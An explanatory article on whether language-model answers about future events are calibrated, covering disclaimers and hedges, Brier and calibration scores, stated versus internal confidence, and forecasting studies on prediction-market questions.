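# Calibration and uncertainty disclosure in language model answers about future events

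## What makes an answer about the future calibrated?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text how text continues. People ask them when a market will bottom, whether a recession is coming and who will win an election. Weather forecasters and statisticians have long judged forecasts that admit doubt by a standard called calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The same standard can apply to a chatbot if its answers contain something to check.

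Chatbots' answers about the future often contain little information. For *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity*, a 2026 article in the consumer-technology publication Tom's Guide, a writer asked four chatbots whether there is an AI bubble and, if so, when it will burst. ChatGPT replied, in the article's paraphrase, that no one can reliably predict this. It then placed its worst scenario in 2027 to 2029, if the AI industry's revenue fails to keep up with spending on infrastructure or customers get less measurable value than they expected. The article reports no probability for any of this. Claude similarly said "No one knows", then gave one advisory firm's best guess, 2027. Perplexity declined to name a year, saying a specific date would be speculation. One writer's trial can't show how common such answers are, but ChatGPT's is a good example.

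### The parts of an answer

An answer about the future can contain several kinds of statement, each of which can be wrong in a different way. A disclaimer is a general warning attached to the answer, such as "nobody can time the market". A hedge weakens one particular claim ("probably", "may", "I think"). A probability is a number for how likely an event is. A range gives a lower and an upper bound for a quantity, and statisticians call it a prediction interval if it comes with a stated probability of containing the true value. A date specifies when an event will happen.

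| Part | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "No one can predict when the bubble will burst" | A forecaster whose dates for such events repeatedly beat a simple guess |
| Hedge | "A correction is likely" | Nothing definite, until someone settles how often "likely" events ought to happen |
| Probability | "70% chance of a recession by December" | Many 70% forecasts, of which clearly more or fewer than 70% come true |
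| Range | "90% chance that the index ends the year between 6,000 and 7,500" | Many 90% ranges, of which clearly more or fewer than 90% contain the outcome |
| Date | "The bubble bursts in 2027" | A burst in some other year, or no burst, under a definition of "burst" that predates the outcome |

These tests mostly can't be applied to ChatGPT's answer. The disclaimer is about forecasters in general, so no single crash can refute it. The answer gives the years 2027 to 2029 without a probability, so readers can't tell whether a burst in that period is meant to be nearly certain or one possibility among several. The years also apply only if AI revenue lags behind spending, so they can't be tested if revenue keeps pace. Even if revenue lags and nothing has burst by 2030, a defender can still say that the answer was describing the worst scenario, not the expected one.

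The disclaimer and the years don't contradict each other. Someone can believe that nobody times crashes reliably and still think some years are more likely than others. A probability for each year, with a good share left for "later or never", would express both beliefs, but the answer doesn't give these probabilities.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it and runs the model again. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, takes two measures of certainty from this process. One is the probability of the token that the model produced. The other is the entropy of the whole distribution,

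$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads.

Suppose a model is answering a question about when a market crash will happen, and as it comes to write the year, it gives "2027" a probability of 40%, "2028" 30% and "2029" 30%. The 40% is the probability that the text continues with "2027", not the probability of a crash in 2027, and it may reflect how often commentators have written that year as much as anything about markets. If the model writes "2027", the reader doesn't see the other possibilities unless later words describe them, and the model generates those words by the same process. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that a phrase like "Confidence: 80%" is itself a token sequence and that models get no explicit training in putting their confidence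 into words, and it proposes a training method for this problem.

Stated confidence is the certainty that an answer expresses, in words or as a number. Internal confidence is the certainty that researchers estimate from the model's token probabilities, its internal activations or the agreement among its repeated answers. Faithfulness is the agreement between stated and internal confidence, whether or not the answer proves correct.

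Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, studied 30 models and found only a weak correlation, 0.135 on average, between the confidence score a model gave on each question and the token probability of its answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship. The researchers don't treat the token probabilities as correct, since those are often miscalibrated too.

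Language models seem to compute their stated confidence separately from the probabilities they assign to the tokens of an answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals outsiders can inspect, and then asked it to rate its confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the model's activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. Altering those activations changed the ratings. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing, before any request for a rating, and retrieves that evaluation later. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer, rate their confidence, and then choose whether to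 keep the answer or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings generally predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without extended reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report that accuracy and stated confidence lie along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so one can change without the other.

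Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that already have an answer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared stated probabilities with token-based ones on real forecasting questions, using models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Both were poorly calibrated against human forecasters, and neither was clearly better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the method of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are identical. Confidence also means something different when the question is about the future. High confidence in a trivia answer means that the answer is probably right, whereas a model could have excellent grounds for a forecast of 60% and the outcome would still be uncertain.

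### Calibration, sharpness and two scores

Calibration leaves the inside of the model aside and compares forecasts with what happened. In symbols, with $Y = 1$ if the event happens and $Y = 0$ if it doesn't, a forecaster is calibrated when

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p$$

for every probability $p$ that she uses. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call this a joint property of the forecasts and the events. Sharpness, by contrast, belongs to the forecasts alone: it is how concentrated they are, or how far they depart from a vague or average answer. Their rule for a good forecaster is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". The proviso matters, because anyone can be sharp by claiming certainty. For ranges, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, offer a practical benchmark,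 under which a method is sharp if its intervals are on average shorter than those of a naive forecast such as one from past climate.

Two scores recur in the research on language models. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability for event $i$, $y_i$ is 1 or 0, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, certainty that is always wrong scores 1, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

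Expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into $B$ groups with similar probabilities and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average probability and $\bar{y}_b$ the share of those events that happened. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, uses both scores on questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events, and adds a third, the Brier skill score:

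$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}.$$

The denominator is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate $\bar{y}$, the fraction of all the events that happened, as the probability. The skill score is positive when the forecasts did better than the base rate and negative when they did worse.

### Twenty events

Three forecasters predict the same twenty events, of which fourteen happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 70% chance. Forecaster B gives ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. B gives the other ten a 50% chance, and five of them happen. Forecaster C gives all twenty a 100% chance.

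| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all twenty | 14 of 20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90% for ten, 50% for ten | 9 of 10, 5 of 10 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C | 100% for all twenty | 14 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.43 |

Each of A's fourteen hits adds a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and each of her six misses adds $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Her total is 4.2 over twenty events, an average of 0.21. B's confident group adds $9 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.81 = 0.90$, and his undecided group adds $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. His total is 3.4, an average of 0.17.

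A and B are both perfectly calibrated on these events, so both have an expected calibration error of zero, but B's forecasts are more informative. Someone who could prepare for only ten of the twenty events could use B's forecasts to choose which ten, while A's forecasts only repeat the base rate. The 0.04 gap between their Brier scores equals the variance of B's forecasts around the 70% average. Among calibrated forecasters, the score always improves as the forecasts vary more from case to case.

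A chatbot could therefore earn a perfect calibration error by reciting base rates. It would be honest and, for most purposes, not much use.

Gneiting and colleagues showed the same contrast on a larger scale by simulating 10,000 forecasts. For each occasion, the simulation draws a mean, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows the mean and issues that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. Both pass the usual check, which is whether a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution, but the climatological forecaster's ranges are about 41% wider. Two other forecasters also appear to pass by eye, although their individual forecasts are distorted. In one of these cases, devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, every forecast is flawed,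 but the errors cancel when the forecasts are pooled.

### What nobody can know and what the model doesn't know

B gave each of the ten events in the second group a 50% chance. The events may really have been toss-ups that nobody could have forecast better, or there may have been evidence that B hadn't read.

The Brier score separates the two, at least on paper. Let $q$ be the probability that a forecaster would reach by making the best use of all the information available at the time. Someone who says $p$ can then expect a score of

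$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures the forecaster's ignorance or error, and it is zero when $p = q$. The term $q(1-q)$ is the same whatever the forecaster says, because it measures irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove with the information available at the time. The formula also shows why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. Reporting a higher or lower number only adds to the squared term.

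For an eclipse $q$ is practically 0 or 1. Astronomers compute eclipses decades ahead, and a total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027. A chatbot that hedges about the date has shown its own ignorance and nothing about the sky. (Whether clouds will hide the eclipse at a given town is another matter, and a year ahead the local climate record is about the best anyone can offer.)

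A scheduled election mixes the two kinds. The date of the next American presidential election, 7 November 2028, is set by law. The winner is uncertain, but polls and news narrow the odds as the day approaches, so a model that can't search the web and whose training data stop a year earlier will be more uncertain than it needs to be. More of the uncertainty about a market low is unavoidable, because traders act on whatever evidence exists and little else can be known beforehand. "Nobody can know" is therefore close to accurate for a market low. It would be false for the eclipse, and for an election it may well mean only that the model hasn't seen the polls.

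The same sentence can thus state a fact about the world or hide a lack of knowledge, and so can a 50% forecast on its own. One remedy is to ask for two numbers. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) prompts models for the probability of an event and then for their confidence in that probability, from 0 to 1. The right reply would be 50% with confidence 1 for a fair coin, but it might be 50% with confidence close to 0 for an obscure by-election. Another prompt in the paper requires a probability in all circumstances and tells a model that can't answer to pick the base rate. A model that follows this instruction becomes Forecaster A, and a reader couldn't tell from the number. Ordinary chat users rarely ask for a second number, and whether models can report it accurately is an empirical question.

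### Why one forecast is not enough

If an AI bubble bursts in 2028, ChatGPT's answer will look prescient, but it would look just as prescient if the model had picked the years at random.

A single forecast can be scored if it states a probability. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 or 0.9025, with lower scores being better. If the event happens, the 95% forecast gets the better score, even though 70% may have fit the evidence better. Yuan and colleagues make this point about forecasts that are revised as news arrives. They argue that judging an intermediate forecast by the final outcome expects the forecaster to know the future and penalizes doubts that were reasonable at the time. They instead compare models with the aggregate human forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, which avoids this problem but assumes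 that the crowd is about right.

A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Any probability in between is a claim about frequencies, so testing it requires a set of forecasts. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation I*, adds that even a large set can reveal miscalibration but cannot prove calibration.

Judging calibration takes more forecasts than intuition suggests. The twenty events above were chosen to match the forecast exactly. If twenty independent events each have a true chance of 70%, anywhere from ten to eighteen of them could easily happen, and exactly fourteen would happen only about one time in five. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give fourteen or more heads about 6% of the time, so a forecaster who gives each toss a 70% chance of heads will sometimes look calibrated or even underconfident. The standard error of the observed share is about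 10 percentage points with twenty forecasts and about 1.5 with 1,000.

Those figures assume that the events are independent, and market events often aren't. A chatbot might give a thousand users the same forecast, a 70% chance of a market crash by 2029. A single outcome would resolve all thousand answers, so they count as one forecast when judging calibration.

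## Does a disclaimer report the model's own uncertainty?

Researchers can check whether a disclaimer such as "nobody can time the market" has any connection to the model's uncertainty about the user's question, even though no single crash can refute the disclaimer.

In *I Asked ChatGPT To Predict When the Next Market Crash Will Be*, a writer for the personal-finance site GOBankingRates paraphrases ChatGPT as saying that it couldn't predict a crash precisely and would never name a date in any case. ChatGPT then said the risk of a crash was higher than usual, because stock prices were high by historical standards and borrowing was still expensive.

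### Two readings of "nobody can know"

On one reading, the disclaimer is a general truth that the model picked up from its training text. Market commentary often repeats it, so a model trained on such commentary will tend to produce it when asked about crashes. The wording fits this reading, since "nobody" refers to forecasters in general and ChatGPT's "never" applies regardless of the evidence about this particular crash.

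On the other reading, the disclaimer expresses the model's own uncertainty about this crash. This is at least possible. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma 3 evaluates its answer as it finishes writing and uses that evaluation when asked for a confidence rating, so such an evaluation might also shape a disclaimer. But the evaluation forms after the answer, and disclaimers usually come first. An opening disclaimer could only reflect what the model has computed from the question and the conversation so far.

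Both readings could be partly right, because a model might have learned the disclaimer from text and still produce it mainly when its uncertainty is high.

There is also a reasonable case that the cause of a disclaimer doesn't matter. When the question is about a market low, the disclaimer is close to accurate, and it may stop someone from betting their savings on a chatbot's guess. Similarly, a pharmacist's warning not to drive after taking a sedative is useful even though every customer gets it, whatever their reflexes. A constant warning also has an advantage over a variable one. If only some answers had disclaimers, users could take a missing disclaimer as a sign that the answer was reliable, and a model that misjudged its own uncertainty would mislead them just when it was most wrong.

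When a model adds the same warning to every answer, someone who asks for ten forecasts can't use the warnings to decide which forecasts to discount.

### The variation test

A disclaimer carries information about a question only if its presence or its strength varies with the uncertainty of that question. This follows from Bayes' rule. Sort questions into those that are hard to predict and those that are easy, and let $D$ stand for the presence of a disclaimer. Then

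$$\frac{\Pr(\text{hard}\mid D)}{\Pr(\text{easy}\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(D\mid\text{hard})}{\Pr(D\mid\text{easy})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{hard})}{\Pr(\text{easy})}.$$

If the model attaches disclaimers equally often to hard and easy questions, a disclaimer gives the reader no reason to change their estimate of whether a question is hard. Suppose half of a user's questions are hard. If the model attaches disclaimers to 95% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones, seeing a disclaimer raises the chance that the question is hard from 50% to 51%. If the rates are 90% and 10%, it raises the chance to 90%.

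Disclaimers can be nearly constant, as safety warnings show. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 50 harmless questions with a safety angle, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. The asker was anonymous or claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. The models included a caveat in about 90% of answers to researchers and 99% of answers to patients, with the other two groups in between. The text identifying the asker as a patient also mentioned a new prescription, which may itself call for caution. Because caveats were so common, readers can learn little from one about the particular hazard. However, all 50 questions were safety-relevant, so the experiment can't show whether caveats disappear when there is no hazard, and it didn't cover financial disclaimers.

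Disclaimers that vary by topic don't show that a model is reporting its own uncertainty either. A model that adds a disclaimer whenever the word "market" appears will add more of them to uncertain questions, because markets are hard to predict. But those disclaimers depend only on the topic, which the user already knows. A useful experiment would vary predictability within one topic, as in this set of questions for October 2026.

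| Question | How predictable it is |
|---|---|
| Will the New York Stock Exchange open for trading on Friday 25 December 2026? | Settled by the calendar: no |
| Will the S&P 500 close tomorrow within 10% of today's close? | Almost certain: yes |
| Will the S&P 500 be higher in ten years than it is today? | Likely, on the historical record |
| Will the S&P 500 close higher tomorrow than today? | Little better than a coin toss |
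| In which month will the next bear market reach its low? | Hardly at all |

With 40 questions of each kind and 20 fresh chats per question, the experiment would produce 4,000 answers. The prompts should be questions an ordinary user might type, with no instruction about uncertainty. Raters who don't know how predictable each question is would record whether each answer contains a disclaimer and how strong it is. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for the events, because the experiment compares disclaimers with predictability, not outcomes.

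A second comparison would separate uncertainty about the event itself from the model's own uncertainty. Researchers could ask about a local election twice, once without polls and once with the latest polls in the prompt. The best available forecast is the same both times because the polls exist either way, but the model has more information the second time. If disclaimers report the model's own uncertainty, they should weaken when the polls are added. If they get stronger down the table but don't change when the polls are added, the model has learned which kinds of question are hard, which would be useful to a reader but wouldn't be a report of its own uncertainty.

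### Scoring words against internal confidence

The second comparison calls for a measure of internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, obtain one by asking the model the same question 20 more times. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, acts as a judge. It splits the original answer into separate assertions and checks each one against every rerun. The inconsistency $x_k$ is 0 if rerun $k$ supports the assertion, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judge gives no clear verdict. The model's confidence in assertion $A$ is then

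$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}x_k.$$

The judge also rates how decisively the answer puts each assertion, from 0 to 1. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of hedging phrases in short answers, and 0.68 with people's ratings of 800 longer texts. Faithfulness is one minus the mean gap between decisiveness and confidence over the $N$ assertions in the answer:

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n)-\text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

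Suppose a chatbot answers, "No one can predict when the AI bubble will burst. It will burst in 2027." Both assertions are flat, so the judge gives each a decisiveness of 1. All 20 reruns repeat the disclaimer, which makes the model's confidence in it 1 and the gap zero. Only eight reruns give 2027, and the other twelve give later years, so confidence in the date is 0.4 and the gap is 0.6. The score is

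$$F=1-\frac{0+0.6}{2}=0.7.$$

Without the disclaimer, the same date claim scores 0.4. Adding the disclaimer raises the score by 0.3 but doesn't change the mismatch between the date and the model's confidence. Hedging the date itself would remove the mismatch. If the judge rated "It may burst in 2027" at 0.4, the answer would score 1 with or without the disclaimer. A different judge might decide that the disclaimer softens the date and rate the date at 0.7, which would raise the original answer's score to 0.85. The score therefore depends on how the judge treats disclaimers, which is the question in dispute.

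Forecasts raise a further difficulty, because agreement among reruns shows only that the model keeps arriving at the same answer. If all 20 reruns gave 2027, the model's confidence would be 1, and stating that date without a hedge would count as perfectly faithful, however thin the evidence for it. A model can also be consistent about an event that it treats as uncertain, for example by saying "there is a 60% chance of a recession" in every rerun.

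### Hedges on factual questions

Liu and colleagues scored 16 models on ten benchmarks covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Their average gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model can't do well just because it faced easy questions. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because the gap between its stated and internal confidence averages one half. When not told to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, and average decisiveness stayed close to 1 even when internal confidence was very low.

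Instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers took the best of several short prompts for each collection, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. They then tried longer instructions that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. On one trivia collection, these took GPT-4o mini from 0.57 to 0.75. (Developers can also train models to hedge faithfully.)

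However, a higher score doesn't prove that a model hedges in the right places. A model that puts the same middling hedge on every one-claim answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, has an average gap of 0.25. It therefore scores 0.75, even though readers learn nothing from its hedges.

The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is closer to the variation test. Liu and colleagues computed it for each model across collections and prompts. For 14 of the 16 models it lay between −0.22 and 0.23, so the decisiveness of their answers hardly varied with their internal confidence.

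Hedging words could still convey a model's confidence if the model used them consistently, even with its own meanings. "Perhaps" might go with high confidence in one model's answers, and a user who learned this could still interpret it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question collections. For each hedging phrase, the study averaged the model's internal confidence, again estimated from repeated answers, over all the sentences containing it.

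The phrases had nearly the same meaning. Within a collection, the standard deviation of their average confidences was 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest spread. If a model's phrases average a confidence of 0.8, a spread of 8% means a typical phrase is within about 0.06 of 0.8. The averages also differed between collections, so a user who learned what "probably" meant in science answers couldn't safely assume it meant the same in history answers.

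The ranking of phrases by confidence was consistent between collections mostly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. Excluding it lowered the average correlation between collections from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. If disclaimers behave similarly, a reader might learn something from the presence of a disclaimer but very little from its wording. However, the models in this study had instructions to hedge when uncertain, which ordinary users seldom give.

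Sadi and colleagues gave no such instruction. They asked their five models 142 factual questions and coded each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were not coded as hedged, though some of these contained weak hedges such as "likely", which counted as qualified. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have reduced hedging.

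Hedges gave some indication of which answers were wrong. They appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and 64% of hedged answers were wrong, against 40% of unhedged ones. The researchers measured how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a stronger hedge than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

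Based on the two hedging rates, if each wrong answer is paired with each right one, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about $0.247\times0.889=22\%$ of pairs. About 70% of pairs are tied, mostly because neither answer has a hedge, so hedges wouldn't help a reader spot the error in those pairs. Adding half the ties to the 22% gives 0.57, and the full three-level coding gives 0.56.

The same experiment includes a version of the variation test. Each question also appeared with its subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" and any answer was a guess. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Wrong answers carried hedges slightly more often than before (27.3% against 22.3%), though the difference could easily be due to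 chance. Right answers carried them twice as often (16.4% against 8.2%). Together these figures imply that hedging rose only from about 14% to 22% of all attempted answers, so most guesses still carried no hedge.

These results all concern questions that already have answers, and hedges on particular claims rather than disclaimers about a whole subject. Models may use far more cautious language on market questions than on trivia, so the 75.3% shouldn't be applied to forecasts. The weak link between caution and uncertainty might also hold for forecasts, but that needs to be tested.

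### Readiness to commit

Even if a disclaimer reports something inside the model, it may not be the chance of being wrong. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will later keep or withdraw its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Across eight models and four sets of benchmark questions, the AUROC for the later choice was on average 0.16 higher than for correctness. For confidence based on token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

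One innocent explanation for such a gap is that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withdraws every answer whose stated confidence falls below some cutoff. Stated confidence would then predict withdrawals very well because it determines them, but it would predict correctness less well because it is noisy.

Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models without extended reasoning. He removed from the ratings everything that the token probabilities could account for, since those were the best available guide to correctness. What remained still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, which noise alone should not do, but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance, at 0.49. The ratings seem to partly reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer, separate from the evidence for that answer.

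Activations inside Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A simple classifier used activations from just after the model had answered, before it had seen the option to withdraw. It predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

This complicates the second reading of a disclaimer. "I can't give you a date" might accurately reflect that the model is unlikely to commit to a date, while revealing little about whether a date would be wrong. ChatGPT's remark that it would never give a specific date could be a report of this kind, but that is conjecture, since Kumaran's models were answering benchmark questions and rating their confidence on request.

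### Internal confidence in stock forecasts

The second reading also requires the model's internal confidence to be related to how its forecasts turn out. Otherwise, even a perfectly faithful disclaimer would not help an investor. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, looked for such a relationship in the stock market. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100,000 Reuters news items, each about a single company, and asked it to answer with one letter whether the stock's return would be positive (A) or negative (B). They measured internal confidence as the distance between the probability of "A" and one half, after rescaling the two letters' probabilities to add up to 1.

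The researchers sorted the forecasts into five equal groups by internal confidence and compared each forecast with the sign of the stock's return that day. Forecasts in the least confident group were right about 51% of the time. Accuracy rose with each group, to 64.7% in the most confident one.

The model's internal confidence helped to rank forecasts, but the probabilities were far too extreme to treat as the chance of being right. When the researchers repeated the task with slightly altered prompts, internal confidence averaged about 0.48 on a scale that ends at 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 98% for the chosen letter.

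GPT-4o is unlikely to have recalled the outcomes on a large scale, although the evidence can't rule out a few remembered cases. The sample runs from October 2023 to December 2024, and the model's stated training cutoff is October 2023, so any overlap should be confined to the first weeks. Chen and colleagues also tested for recall by asking GPT-4o for the daily returns of stock indices between 2018 and 2023 with no other information. Its internal confidence was much higher when it recalled a return accurately. If it had relied on memory for the news forecasts, its confidence should have been higher for news from before the cutoff, but it was about the same in the year before and the year after.

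The timing of the news is a bigger problem. The items appeared between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., but the researchers scored them against the day's return from open to close. A story published at 1 p.m. might mention that the shares had already fallen that morning. The model would then be reading part of the outcome, so the 64.7% may overstate its forecasting ability.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. It used news published while the market was closed and measured returns during the next trading session. Buying stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news earned a Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of 4.24. Keeping only the forecasts with high internal confidence raised the ratio to 5.15. The researchers could not distinguish the returns from low-confidence forecasts from zero. These figures leave out trading costs, which would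 be high for a portfolio that changes every day.

In this experiment GPT-4o also stated its confidence as a number, after giving its letter. Selecting forecasts by that number did not improve the Sharpe ratio, which fell from 4.24 to 3.71, though the drop could be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated a similar prompt on the same news items, random sampling sometimes produced "A" and sometimes "B". The model's stated confidence was on average 0.034 higher after an "A", on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the news was the same, the difference came from the randomly drawn letter. In an answer that opens with a disclaimer, the date depends on the disclaimer instead, because the model writes the date with the disclaimer already in its context.

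The stock experiments show that a model can have internal confidence worth reporting on a question about the future. They can't show whether disclaimers report that confidence, because the answers consisted only of a letter and a number. None of these five studies measured disclaimers on forecasting questions. Sadi and colleagues registered a set of 30 questions about matters later than the models' training data, which would have come closer to doing so, but they didn't run it.

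A user can ask for the date of the next crash in several fresh chats. If the year keeps changing, that is better evidence of the model's uncertainty than a disclaimer that appears every time.

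## How good are the probabilities that models give?

If a chatbot gives probabilities for a few hundred events, such as a 30% chance of a recession, anyone can wait for the outcomes and compute a Brier score. Researchers have done this for elections, share prices, football matches and unproved theorems. Some models scored worse than a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and some systems scored about as well as the best human forecasters. Much of the variation in scores comes from what information the models had and how the researchers asked for the probabilities.

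### Why the outcome must come after the training data

A forecasting test needs questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, such as whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates in September. The model gives a probability, and researchers score it after the date passes. Because waiting is slow, many studies ask the model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date.

A model tested on past events may have already read the outcome, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, a model whose training text runs to 2024 can give a 95% chance that American shares will fall in 2022 because it has read that they fell. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu that treats leakage in economic forecasting as a problem of identification, because a correct answer could come from memory or from skill, and we can't tell which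 from the score alone. It also cites an experiment in which instructing models to forget later events did not reproduce real ignorance of them. Web search can also cause leakage, since a search for news from March may turn up an article from June that mentions the result.

Studies can avoid this by using only events that resolve after the training data ends or, better, by recording the forecasts before the events happen. But training cutoffs are fuzzy, and a study can easily misplace the boundary. Li and colleagues label every event from 30 June 2025 onward as "post-cutoff", but they list later cutoffs for three of their models: July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. About 40% of the "post-cutoff" events for Sonnet 4.6 came before its listed cutoff. This seems to have had little effect on the results, because Sonnet 4.6 scored no better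 on the "post-cutoff" events overall than Sonnet 4.5, whose training data could cover far fewer of them.

### A bare question with no search

The same study comes closest to what happens when someone types a question into a chatbot that doesn't search the web. Li and colleagues took 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on events. They gave six models only the text of each question and asked for a probability.

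On the roughly 1,500 "post-cutoff" questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the base rate as the probability of every event would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models' scores were 11% to 15% better. Of Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 models, the larger scored about the same as the base rate and the smaller scored worse. Newer or more expensive Claude models did no better than older or cheaper ones.

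A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the points went:

$$\text{BS} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}.$$

Reliability (REL) is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution (RES) measures how far the observed frequencies differ between groups of forecasts, and higher is better. Uncertainty (UNC) is the score of the base-rate forecaster. For Claude Opus the numbers are

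$$0.012 - 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.$$

The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so a typical forecast was about 11 percentage points off the observed frequency. In the earlier example of twenty events, Forecaster B, who said 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest, had a resolution of 0.04. Opus separated likely from unlikely events nearly as well, but miscalibration cancelled about a third of the benefit. Perfect calibration would have improved its score only to 0.181, and any further improvement would have required knowing more about the individual events.

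### What KalshiBench measured

Nel judged models much more harshly in December 2025, using KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the Kalshi exchange that had resolved in October and November. Five models read each question and its resolution rules, without searching the web. All five were overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate. GPT-5.2, run with extended reasoning, had the worst expected calibration error, 0.395. Nel reports an "accuracy" of 33.7% for its 104 forecasts at 90% or more.

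That finding is less alarming than it seems, because Nel also reports that only 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers above 90% confidence were wrong.

The two figures are consistent if "accuracy" here means the share of events that happened, rather than the share of answers that were right. The published counts support this. For GPT-5.2, multiplying each confidence group's "accuracy" by its number of forecasts and adding the results gives 121. That matches the number of events that happened, 121 of 300, whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 questions correctly. The sum is also 121 for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

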